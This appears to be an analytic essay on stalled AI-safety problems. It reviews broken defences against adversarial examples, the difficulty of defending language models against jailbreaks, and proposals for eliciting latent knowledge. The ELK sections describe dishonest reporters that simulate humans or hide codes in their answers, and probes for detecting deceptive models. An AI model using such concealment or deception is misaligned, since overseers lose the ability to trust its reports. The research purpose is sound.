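These five cases don't show how often stalled problems get solved, because people write histories of problems that ended in a solution or a famous proof of impossibility. When researchers quietly give up, usually no one writes about it, and often there is no record of what they tried.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that researchers eventually solve 100 of 1,000 stalled problems and abandon the other 900. If half of the solved problems become well known, but only 2% of the abandoned ones do, people will remember 50 successes and 18 failures. Judging by those, they will think that about 74% of stalled problems get solved, when the true figure is 10%.

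Reports of AI solutions have the same bias. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's remark in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". A better estimate of the success rate requires a list of problems chosen before the work began, and a few such lists now exist.

| Who ran the test | Problems tried | New solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
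| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI with GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | at least 372 | 9% |

The shares aren't comparable, because the problems differed in difficulty and the models had different budgets. Some of the counts also overstate what was solved. DeepMind's nine solutions in May were to formal statements, some of which were only parts or variants of a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine solutions unambiguously resolved only four of Erdős's problems. OpenAI supplied computer-checkable proofs for only 127 of its 372 claimed solutions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), and has not said which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve. The company had withdrawn three of the manuscripts by the time thezvi reviewed the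 release in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

Lists of open problems have their own bias toward harder problems, because people have usually solved the easier ones already. Mathematicians also count a problem as solved when someone disproves the conjecture, as Astra did for two of its five. A proof that no method can make an AI system safe in some respect would also settle the question, but developers would still have no way to make the system safe in that respect.

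## What do the broken defences against adversarial examples show?

Of the three alignment cases, adversarial examples have by far the longest record. Researchers have written thousands of papers about small, deliberate changes that make a model mislabel an image, and nobody has found a complete defence. Other researchers have retested many of the proposed defences, so we know more than usual about why they failed.

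### The standard test

Most of this research studies one version of the problem, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and may change every pixel of an image, but only slightly. The model must still label the image correctly.

The most common version uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of test photographs it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit.

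Researchers cannot measure robust accuracy exactly, because with up to 17 choices for each value, one photograph can have about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, too many to test. Instead, they attack the model and count the photographs that it still gets right. This gives only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower the score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a model whose designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. A standard set of attacks lowered it to 18.5%, and a longer run of one of those attacks lowered it to 7.4%.

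### Two rounds of re-testing

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a mathematical proof that it could.

Seven of them shared the flaw of hiding the model's *gradient* or making it misleading. The gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and most attacks rely on it. The usual attacks therefore failed, although images that would fool the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues used attacks that allowed for this and completely defeated six of the seven, reducing four to 0% accuracy, and partly defeated the other.

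The remaining two defences used *adversarial training*, which means training a model to label altered images correctly, and neither hid its gradient. Under attack, one still labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while the other managed 15%, even though its attacker could make changes only about half as large.

Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen newer defences from leading conferences. They had reason to expect better results, because designers had begun testing their defences with attacks made specifically for them. Almost nobody did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly everyone did by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences, and most added no robustness. They contacted the designers of every defence, and all accepted that the attacks worked except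 one team, which didn't reply.

Nicholas Carlini, who took part in both studies, later warned alignment researchers not to repeat his field's mistakes. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2024), he said that the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. In 2020, the best scores on CIFAR-10 were rising steadily enough that he could imagine them reaching about 90% by the time of the talk, but he said they had reached a plateau. He also played a recording of himself breaking a defence that a top security conference had accepted earlier that year. He changed one character of code, and the model's accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

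### Bad tests and bad defences

Many people blame this record on poor testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the difficulty of testing a large contributing factor. Tramèr and colleagues, who needed no new tools to break the thirteen defences, describe the problem with current evaluations as "methodological rather than technical".

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) gives three reasons for the poor tests. Testing a defence properly is difficult, especially for people without a background in security. Each big conference received between 50 and 100 defences and had too few qualified reviewers, so some bad defences got through by luck. And someone who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to try hard to break it, because a broken defence is a negative result that nobody will publish.

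Poor testing explains why conferences accepted defences that didn't work, but not why the defences failed. If every designer had tested perfectly, there would have been far fewer papers, but the models would have been no more robust. Better tests would have helped only indirectly, by showing people sooner that they should try something else.

Seven of the nine defences from 2018 relied on the same false premise, that if the usual attacks find no harmful change, there isn't one. Their failures are therefore little more informative than a single failure would have been. It is harder to say how many independent failures the thirteen defences from 2020 represent. Tramèr and colleagues chose them for their variety, and no single attack strategy would have defeated them all. But Carlini writes that they often failed in the same way as the earlier ones, by making the gradient hard to use, even though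 their designers had argued at length that they didn't.

The flaw was still common in 2022. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that defences which add random noise to a network often appear robust because they hide its gradients. Designers had been treating the absence of five warning signs from the 2018 study as proof that their defences did not have this problem, although the study had said that the signs might not cover every case.

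The figure of 9,000 papers therefore greatly overstates the number of separate attempts. It also includes papers that propose attacks or study adversarial examples without trying to stop them.

The published record has another bias. According to Carlini, reviewers tended to reject papers that claimed a defence worked only against a more limited attacker, and to accept papers that claimed it worked against every attacker. The broader claims were nearly always wrong. A field that mainly publishes its most ambitious claims will look less successful than it is, because its more modest successes are harder to find.

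### The approach that survived

An ordinary model learns by adjusting its weights θ to reduce its average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the model, L measures the model's error, and δ is any change to the image within the attacker's limit. In practice, an attack program searches for a δ that makes L large for each image during training, so training takes several times as much computation.

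Unlike the defences with hidden gradients, adversarial training has withstood repeated testing, and it has slowly improved. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust models by attacking them all in the same way. Its best entries in 2021 were all versions of adversarial training with additions such as extra data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The table shows the best results at different times and the same models' accuracy on unaltered photographs.

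| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47% | 87% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2024 (early) | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| 2024 (latest record) | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The first figure was measured with an older attack, so the early gains may be slightly larger than they look. Robust accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points in the first three years and 9 in the next three. Carlini was right that progress had slowed, but "plateau" is a little too strong.

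The newest model in Bunzel's analysis dates from 2024. This doesn't show that adversarial training has reached its limit, because many researchers had moved on to language models by then, and a record that stops improving is evidence of difficulty only if people are still trying to beat it.

The leaderboard also makes adversarial training look more dominant than it is, because its rules exclude some alternatives. Croce and colleagues don't accept models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices, or models that solve an optimization problem for every image. These exclusions are reasonable, since most defences of these kinds had only made attacks harder to carry out, and the standard attacks can't test them reliably. But the rules also exclude *randomized smoothing*, a useful approach that doesn't depend on adversarial training.

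Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the model label each copy and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, a mathematical proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the original image can alter the answer. The guarantee covers even attacks not yet invented, apart from a tiny chance of error from using a limited number of copies. In his slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini calls guaranteed robustness on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the result that surprised him most. Part of the improvement came from an image generator built for other purposes.

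These guarantees cover only very small changes. In a typical ImageNet test, the permitted change, spread evenly over the whole picture, would move each colour value by about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Still, researchers now have two approaches that provide some real robustness. The record is strong evidence against hiding gradients as a defence and against claims that any existing method protects completely, but much weaker evidence that robustness is unattainable.

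### Three explanations of why robustness is hard

Several theorists have tried to explain why even the best methods fall so far short. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness can conflict with ordinary accuracy. They imagined a classifier with one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and thousands of weak clues, each barely better than a guess. Together the weak clues are almost always right, so an accurate classifier will use them. But an attacker can make a small change to every weak clue and reverse what they show in total. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting, with attacks of that size, a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

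0.95δ / 0.05

A classifier that is right 99% of the time would therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack. One that uses only the strong clue would be right 95% of the time with or without an attack, provided the attacker's changes are too small to reverse that clue.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real photographs aren't like this. They found that in CIFAR-10, even the closest pairs of photographs with different labels differ in some colour value by more than six times the attacker's limit. If the classes are that far apart, some classifier can be both accurate and robust on those photographs. They attribute the conflict to current training methods.

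The leaderboard supports Yang's side to some extent. Bunzel calculated that the 98 robust models averaged 87.5% on unaltered photographs, while the ten most robust averaged 93.7%. If greater robustness always reduced accuracy, we would expect the most robust models to score lower. But the ten best models also tend to be larger and to have learned from more data, and their average is still about 6 points below the best ordinary model's score of 99.5%. Yang's argument also shows only that a suitable classifier exists, not how to learn it from a limited number of examples. The computational hardness results discussed earlier leave open the possibility that learning it would take too long.

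Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2018 that robust learning simply needs more data. In a simple model where each example consists of d numbers, they proved that one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes roughly √d examples. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, for which √d is about 55. Consistent with this, extra data has improved the scores.

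In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke added a reason to build larger networks. Their *law of robustness* states that, under certain assumptions, a network that fits n noisy examples of d numbers each needs about n × d weights if its output is to change smoothly as the input changes. With fewer weights, the network can still fit the examples, but small changes to the input can have large effects. For the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million. The record-holding models of 2023 had more weights than that but classified only about 71% of images correctly under attack. This is consistent with the law, which gives only a minimum size, so a network that large may still not be robust.

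None of these theorems proves that photographs can't be classified robustly. Each depends on a simplified model of the data, and two of them suggest a remedy that researchers can try.

### More data, larger networks and mislabelled tests

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried both remedies together in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They adversarially trained networks of different sizes on up to 500 million images, most of them made by image generators. Their largest network set the 73.7% record of early 2024.

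They also fitted a formula to the results of their training runs. In its simplest version, the model's error under attack is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

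That is about a billion times the computing used in their large training runs, so the estimate extrapolates very far. It also assumes people will keep using the same kind of network and training. Within those limits, it is better evidence than a list of failures, because it predicts what more effort on this approach would achieve. A funder could reasonably conclude that simply making these models larger won't solve the problem.

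Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered photographs, out of 10,000, that their best model had got wrong, to find out where the remaining errors came from. On average, they identified about 64% of these correctly. If they would also have recognized every photograph that the model got right, their average score on all 10,000 would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit for models.

The team judged that 727 of the altered photographs no longer showed what their labels said. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people gave the same answer, which differed from the label, for example because a horse had come to look like some other animal. The usual test counts these answers as the model's mistakes.

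If the team is right, the standard formulation wrongly assumes that a change within the limit never alters what a photograph shows. That assumption would be false for about 7% of the test photographs, so no model or person could get a perfect score. But this explains only a minority of the failures. Without those photographs, the model scores 79.5% and the people an estimated 96.5%, so a gap of 17 points remains.

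The human figures are rough because they come from three people who worked on the study, and the images were made to fool the model rather than people. If someone could search for images that fool a particular person, that person's score might be much lower.

### The comparison with encryption

Other security problems looked hopeless before people solved them. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compares his field with symmetric encryption, where the sender and receiver share a secret key. Cryptographers arrived at AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, in less than six years, and he calls it "basically perfect". He complains that after more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

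Another set of slides, Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, shows how far apart the two fields' standards are. It gives rough probabilities that an attack succeeds, which Carlini credits to David Evans.

| Field | Acceptable chance of a successful attack | Chance at which people call the system broken |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 1 in 2¹²⁷ |
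| Computer systems | 1 in 2³² | 1 in 2²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1 |

In machine learning, a defence that fails half the time can be among the best available. Cryptographers, by contrast, start to worry when an attack becomes twice as likely to succeed as it should be, even if the attack would still take longer than the age of the universe.

Carlini concludes that machine learning resembles cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave the field a mathematical definition of secrecy in the 1940s. Researchers don't yet have a good definition of what they want to defend against. The usual limit on pixel changes is a poor measure of how different two pictures look to a person, as the invalid photographs also suggest.

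The comparison with cryptography gives some reason for hope, since centuries of broken ciphers turned out to be weak evidence about whether a good one was possible. But cryptographers had an easier job in one important respect, because they could choose any scrambling operations that someone with the key could reverse. A classifier has to match people's judgments of what a cat looks like, and nobody can write those down as a formula, so robustness may have no simple definition like the one Shannon gave for secrecy.

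In his 2024 talk, Carlini suggested that his field might have chosen too hard a problem by giving the attacker complete access to the model and letting them change any pixel in any way. He advised alignment researchers to avoid problems that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples.

That advice is hard to follow. Suppose developers train a chatbot to give answers that a second model rates highly. Training will favour any answer that the second model rates too highly, just as an attacker would. The developers may be able to limit this by stopping the training early or checking the ratings with people. If they can't, their plan depends on the second model being robust.

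### Why language models made the problem harder

Since the arrival of language models, most of this research has moved to other problems, such as stopping jailbreaks that get a chatbot to give harmful answers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier problem with photographs.

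Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers, because nobody has a precise test for a harmful answer and the attacker can write anything. For photographs, the limit on pixel changes lets people compare two defences under the same conditions. If a language model's weights are public, the attacker may also retrain it. Defending an image classifier against retraining would be pointless, since anyone can retrain one to give wrong labels.

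Research on removing knowledge from models shows how much it can matter when the problem is defined differently. Researchers originally wanted to remove the influence of a single training example, which can be done exactly by retraining without it. For language models, they want to remove a whole subject, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. No list of examples contains exactly that subject, so the old solution no longer applies.

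Evaluation suffers most in the move from image classifiers to language models. Programs find the worst inputs for image classifiers better than people do, but skilled people still did better than programs at attacking language models in the studies that Rando and colleagues cite. A language model defence that survives an automated test may therefore fail as soon as an expert tries to break it. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model can be wrong or be fooled. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so researchers can't be sure of repeating a test. Carlini said in the same talk that he could tell within two days whether a defence for images works, and that he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model.

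Rando and colleagues also discuss reasons for thinking the new problems are easier. One is that a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers altogether, whereas a classifier must recognize cats in some pictures and not in others. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. Carlini was asked whether text might be easier to defend because it offers an attacker far fewer choices than an image does. He agreed it might, but thought researchers wouldn't be able to tell whether they had succeeded.

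If they are right, future failures of jailbreak defences will be even harder to interpret than the failures with photographs. The record for photographs shows fairly clearly which defences failed and why. Without reliable tests for jailbreak defences, people won't know which ones have failed.

### Making attacks more expensive

Most security work accepts imperfect protection. A bank's safe has a rating for how long it resists a burglar with good tools, and the bank makes sure a guard arrives before that time runs out. In his slides, Carlini distinguishes robustness against the worst possible attack from robustness against practical attacks, and he thinks researchers still have a chance of achieving the second.

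There is some evidence that attacks on language models have become harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tested, but that doing so was taking longer. For misuse of biology, they took about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on many different requests for one model, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

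Both models failed by the strict standard. The difference between them still matters to someone deciding whether to release a model, because many people will try something for 10 minutes and far fewer will keep going for a day. But the comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and 7 hours is not much of an obstacle to a determined group.

A safeguard that fails regularly can also be useful. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, each independently of the others (the numbers here are invented). Someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. If the company closes the account after five suspicious attempts, the chance falls to 5%. An attacker with 20 accounts has a 63% chance again, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts, which has nothing to do with machine learning.

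Rando and colleagues accept that layers of safeguards protect users from harmful content, and that newer models may generally be harder to attack. They object that companies keep many of the details secret, so outsiders can't test the safeguards thoroughly, and that rare failures matter more as models become more capable. Making attacks harder isn't enough where a single success would be catastrophic and some attackers have the resources to succeed anyway.

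The measured effort needed for an attack has the same weakness as robust accuracy. It is based on the best method the testers found, and somebody else may find one that takes less effort.

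## What do the countered proposals for eliciting latent knowledge show?

Unlike defences against adversarial examples, which failed when somebody attacked them, most proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) failed before anyone built them, because somebody described a situation in which they wouldn't work. How much such a failure shows depends on how likely the situation is.

### The diamond and the camera

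*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a story in which an AI system operates a vault's complicated machinery to protect a diamond while people watch through a camera. The system contains a *predictor*, a model that predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

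Some videos look good even though the diamond is gone, for example because a robber has put a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the picture into account. So it has information that people watching the video don't.

The obvious way to extract that information is to train a second model, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can provide correct answers only for situations they understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope it also answers honestly about situations they don't understand.

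Two very different reporters could result:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor knows about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people understand what happened, so training cannot distinguish them. When the robber's picture fools everyone, the translator answers "no" if asked whether the diamond is still there, and the simulator answers "yes".

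Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If people label 10,000 videos and get 50 of them wrong, training would favour the human simulator, because it can match all 10,000 labels, including the mistakes, while an honest reporter with perfect information matches only 9,950.

### The standard of success

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges proposals through a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter. A "breaker" describes a possible predictor and a dishonest reporter that the training might produce. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent, but not that it is unlikely. If the story is consistent, the proposal fails.

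In one round, the builder proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the videos herself. She might exploit one of 100 software flaws that a person could think of, while the observers happen to check for three others. Training would then penalize a reporter that imitates the observers, because its answers would contradict her labels. The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons like a person but checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter would match her labels but miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

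Christiano and colleagues require a breaker's example in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information to identify the error. They also require that a successful method add only a little computation to training the AI system. That requirement excludes some otherwise attractive ideas, such as having AI assistants teach people everything the predictor knows, because this might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

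They chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that works on today's systems could stop working soon after AI overtakes people, with little warning and no time to find another. They also thought a worst-case solution might be easier to find, since researchers can test ideas on simple imaginary cases without waiting for experiments. In December 2021 they saw little reason to think they were stuck, and they hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress or have a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

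### 197 proposals, far fewer ideas

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197, according to its *ELK prize results*, and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. A proposal earned a prize if it got past every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then looked for new counterexamples and found at least one for each main family of winning proposals.

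The organizers sorted about 90% of the submissions into families by the counterexamples that defeated them. They wrote that most entries explored approaches the organizers had already considered, and that they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This overlap isn't very surprising, since entrants were responding to the same long report, which described a series of strategies and explained why each failed.

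The list of winners has 29 entries in six families, and 16 of them belong to one family. By the formula, the effective number of approaches is about 2.7. The winners may not be typical of all 197 proposals, but the contest clearly produced far fewer than 197 independent attempts.

### A reporter that is useful to another AI

The largest family of proposals started from a difference between the two reporters. If two situations produce the same video, a human simulator gives the same answers about both, while a direct translator's answers depend on what really happened. So the translator's answers contain more information about the predictor's internal state.

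Simply rewarding varied answers doesn't work, because a dishonest reporter can pick a story at random from those that fit the video. The winning proposals were to reward useful information instead. They involved training another AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity, and rewarding the reporter when that AI did well.

A dishonest reporter could respond by hiding a code in its wording. If it can phrase each answer in eight ways, it can pass on three extra bits per answer without changing what the answer means to a person. Proposals that failed against this trick got only an honorable mention. Better proposals limited the reporter to short answers and checked that they were consistent with each other.

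The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s counterexample to the better versions is a reporter that hides the code in its choice of story. People cannot check what is happening on the far side of the moon, so a reporter could give whatever description carries the most information. Questions about the moon are easy to leave out, but the same problem arises in any case of possible tampering, because the video leaves many details unsettled, including whether anyone tampered at all. It isn't clear that a reporter could do this without an impractical amount of computation, and ARC calls the idea that it could "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption".

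### A reporter that changes its answers smoothly

Another winning proposal describes a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera to show it a film of the undisturbed room, then takes the diamond. He takes one second to raise the screen on his first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. The camera records the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames.

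Almost nothing changes in the room between the ninth attempt and the tenth. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both, while a human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". The proposal therefore penalizes a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

But a small change in the predictor's state may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" changes its state only slightly but reverses the meaning. An honest reporter would have to change its answers abruptly and incur the penalty, while the human simulator might avoid it. ARC knew of no definition of smoothness that reliably favours the honest reporter.

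### The assumption behind the counterexamples

Many of the counterexamples work only if simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating what the predictor knows. Otherwise, the dishonest reporter has no advantage in training. The table gives the main assumption behind six of these counterexamples.

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter gets through | What the counterexample assumes |
|---|---|---|
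| Reward varied answers | It picks a story at random from those that fit the video | Simulating is simpler than translating |
| Penalize reporters that would help predict people's beliefs | It scrambles its human simulator so that nothing else can use it | Simulating is simpler, even with the scrambling |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | It translates the old ways of predicting and simulates people for the new ones | Simulating is simpler, and new ways of predicting can appear without a gradual transition |
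| Reward answers that help another AI | It hides a code in its choice of story | A cheap code exists that passes the consistency checks |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressed version keeps only what a person would believe | A cheap way to compress it like this exists |
| Penalize abrupt changes in answers | It changes its answers less abruptly than an honest reporter would | Small changes in the predictor's state can represent large changes in the world |

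Christiano and colleagues argue for the shared assumption by considering what happens as predictors grow. The human simulator stays the same size because it depends only on how people think. The translator grows because it has to connect human concepts with everything relevant in the predictor. Suppose a simulator needs a million parameters and a translator needs 100 for each of the predictor's concepts (the numbers are invented). For a predictor with 2,000 concepts, the translator needs 200,000 parameters, so a penalty on size favours the honest translator. With 50,000 concepts, it needs 5 million, and the same penalty favours the simulator.

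This argument shows that the assumption could be true, which is all the breaker needs. It doesn't show whether a real predictor would ever reach that point, or at what size. The translator can also reuse work the predictor has already done, while the simulator must reason through the human view of the situation from scratch. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered a penalty on computing time more promising than the other methods they had examined.

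Many of the objections here rely on a doubtful assumption, whereas in the earlier example the 50 failed attempts did. If the objections' assumption is false, those objections fail together, but that would not make all the defeated proposals valuable. If translating is simpler than simulating and the training labels are accurate, a plain penalty on size should already produce an honest reporter, without the more elaborate methods.

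The elaborate methods could matter most when simulating is only slightly simpler than answering honestly. They force the dishonest reporter to do extra work, such as inventing a code or keeping its answers consistent, which could be enough to make honesty simpler. ARC's rules count such a method as a failure because a conceivable predictor still defeats it, but an engineer might still find it useful.

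The contest is therefore moderately discouraging evidence about the worst-case formulation. It suggests that a solution needs more than accurate labels and a clever penalty. But nobody has proved that every method must fail, and the counterexamples don't show that anyone will build an AI system like the ones they describe.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers can use language models to test whether reporters of real systems tend to translate or simulate. The simplest kind of reporter is a *linear probe*, which calculates a weighted sum of a model's internal values and turns it into an answer.

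In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to train such a probe without telling it which answers were true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and recorded the model's internal activity for both. If p⁺ is the probability that the probe gives the "yes" statement and p⁻ the probability it gives the "no" statement, they trained it to minimize

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

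The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this method doesn't necessarily find knowledge. A probe can reduce both terms to zero by tracking any property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana". It only has to set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the word is there, and do the opposite when it isn't. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to film reviews, the probes usually learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was favourable. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often output her opinion, much as a human simulator would.

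Alex Mallen and colleagues had better results in the same year with probes that learned from correct answers. They trained "quirky" models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They trained the probes on prompts without the name, then tested them on prompts that included it. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the model's lost ability to distinguish true answers from false ones. When the test questions were also harder than the training questions, it still recovered 75%.

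In these models, training usually produced something closer to a direct translator. But the models had already learned the correct answers, in terms that people also use, before the researchers taught them to give Bob's answers. The hardest version of ELK concerns a predictor whose concepts people don't share.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on more realistic kinds of dishonesty than earlier work had covered, such as a model concealing insider trading. They trained the probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still didn't consider this good enough for a robust defence. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

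*Liars' Bench*, also from 2025, tested three detection techniques on 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. All three techniques systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially lies that nobody could recognize from the conversation alone, which are the cases that matter for ELK.

Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, adapted its advice to the user's sex but claimed not to know what it was. One of the best ways to extract such a secret was to write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue. In December 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues described *activation oracles*, language models that take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. The oracles could often recover information that researchers had trained into a model,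 even when the text the model was reading didn't contain it.

An activation oracle closely resembles the reporter in the vault story. Its developers also train it on questions with known answers and hope it generalizes, which is the first method ARC considered and rejected for the worst case. It works often enough to be useful, but nobody can check its answers about things people don't understand.

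In 2026 Helena Casademunt and colleagues studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive topics. The models often made false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had the information. Several simple techniques, including showing the model examples and training it on general honesty, made honest answers more common. Asking a model to judge its own answers also detected many of the falsehoods. No technique eliminated the falsehoods.

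These results are good evidence that people can often get ordinary models to reveal withheld knowledge. In every experiment, though, the researchers had another way to find out the truth, which they needed to score the results.

### From reporters to explanations

ARC has mostly stopped looking for a better way to train a reporter. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano restated the vault problem as distinguishing predictions where the diamond will really stay from those where it will only appear to. The plan was to find an explanation of why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. If someone has put a picture in front of the lens, the camera shows a diamond for a different reason. This approach avoids translating the predictor's knowledge into human concepts. In an interview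 with Mark Xu, Filan (2023) describes the hope as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

The method needs a precise definition of an explanation. Mathematicians often accept informal arguments for claims they can't prove. For example, a simple argument that treats primes as if they were randomly distributed suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. ARC wants a formal language for such arguments, and algorithms that find them for neural networks. People wouldn't be able to read the explanations, but other programs could use them.

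In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) explained why he had become very sceptical of this plan after working on it at ARC for more than a year. One obstacle is that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what its training data contained. If the method treats this as a brute fact, something must stop it from treating "the model behaves well in tests" as a brute fact too, since that good behaviour could be deceptive.

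A method that tries to explain everything has the opposite problem. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. The method could then use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to safety.

Matolcsi also worried about explanations that refer to goals. We expect to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. But "the camera will show a diamond because a competent AI wants it to" is true both of an AI that protects the diamond and of one that tampers with the camera.

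### A goal that can be tested

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more specific goal. Developers want to know how often a model does something catastrophic, but testing it on random inputs won't reveal very rare failures. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example where a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition separately, with about 3 million tests in total, and multiply the results.

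Someone can estimate a network's mean output by averaging its output over n random inputs, with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by n. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network's description, that lets an algorithm estimate the mean at least as accurately in about the same time without relying on random samples. The algorithm has to achieve this on average over many questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer. ARC expects that a method that always matches sampling would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

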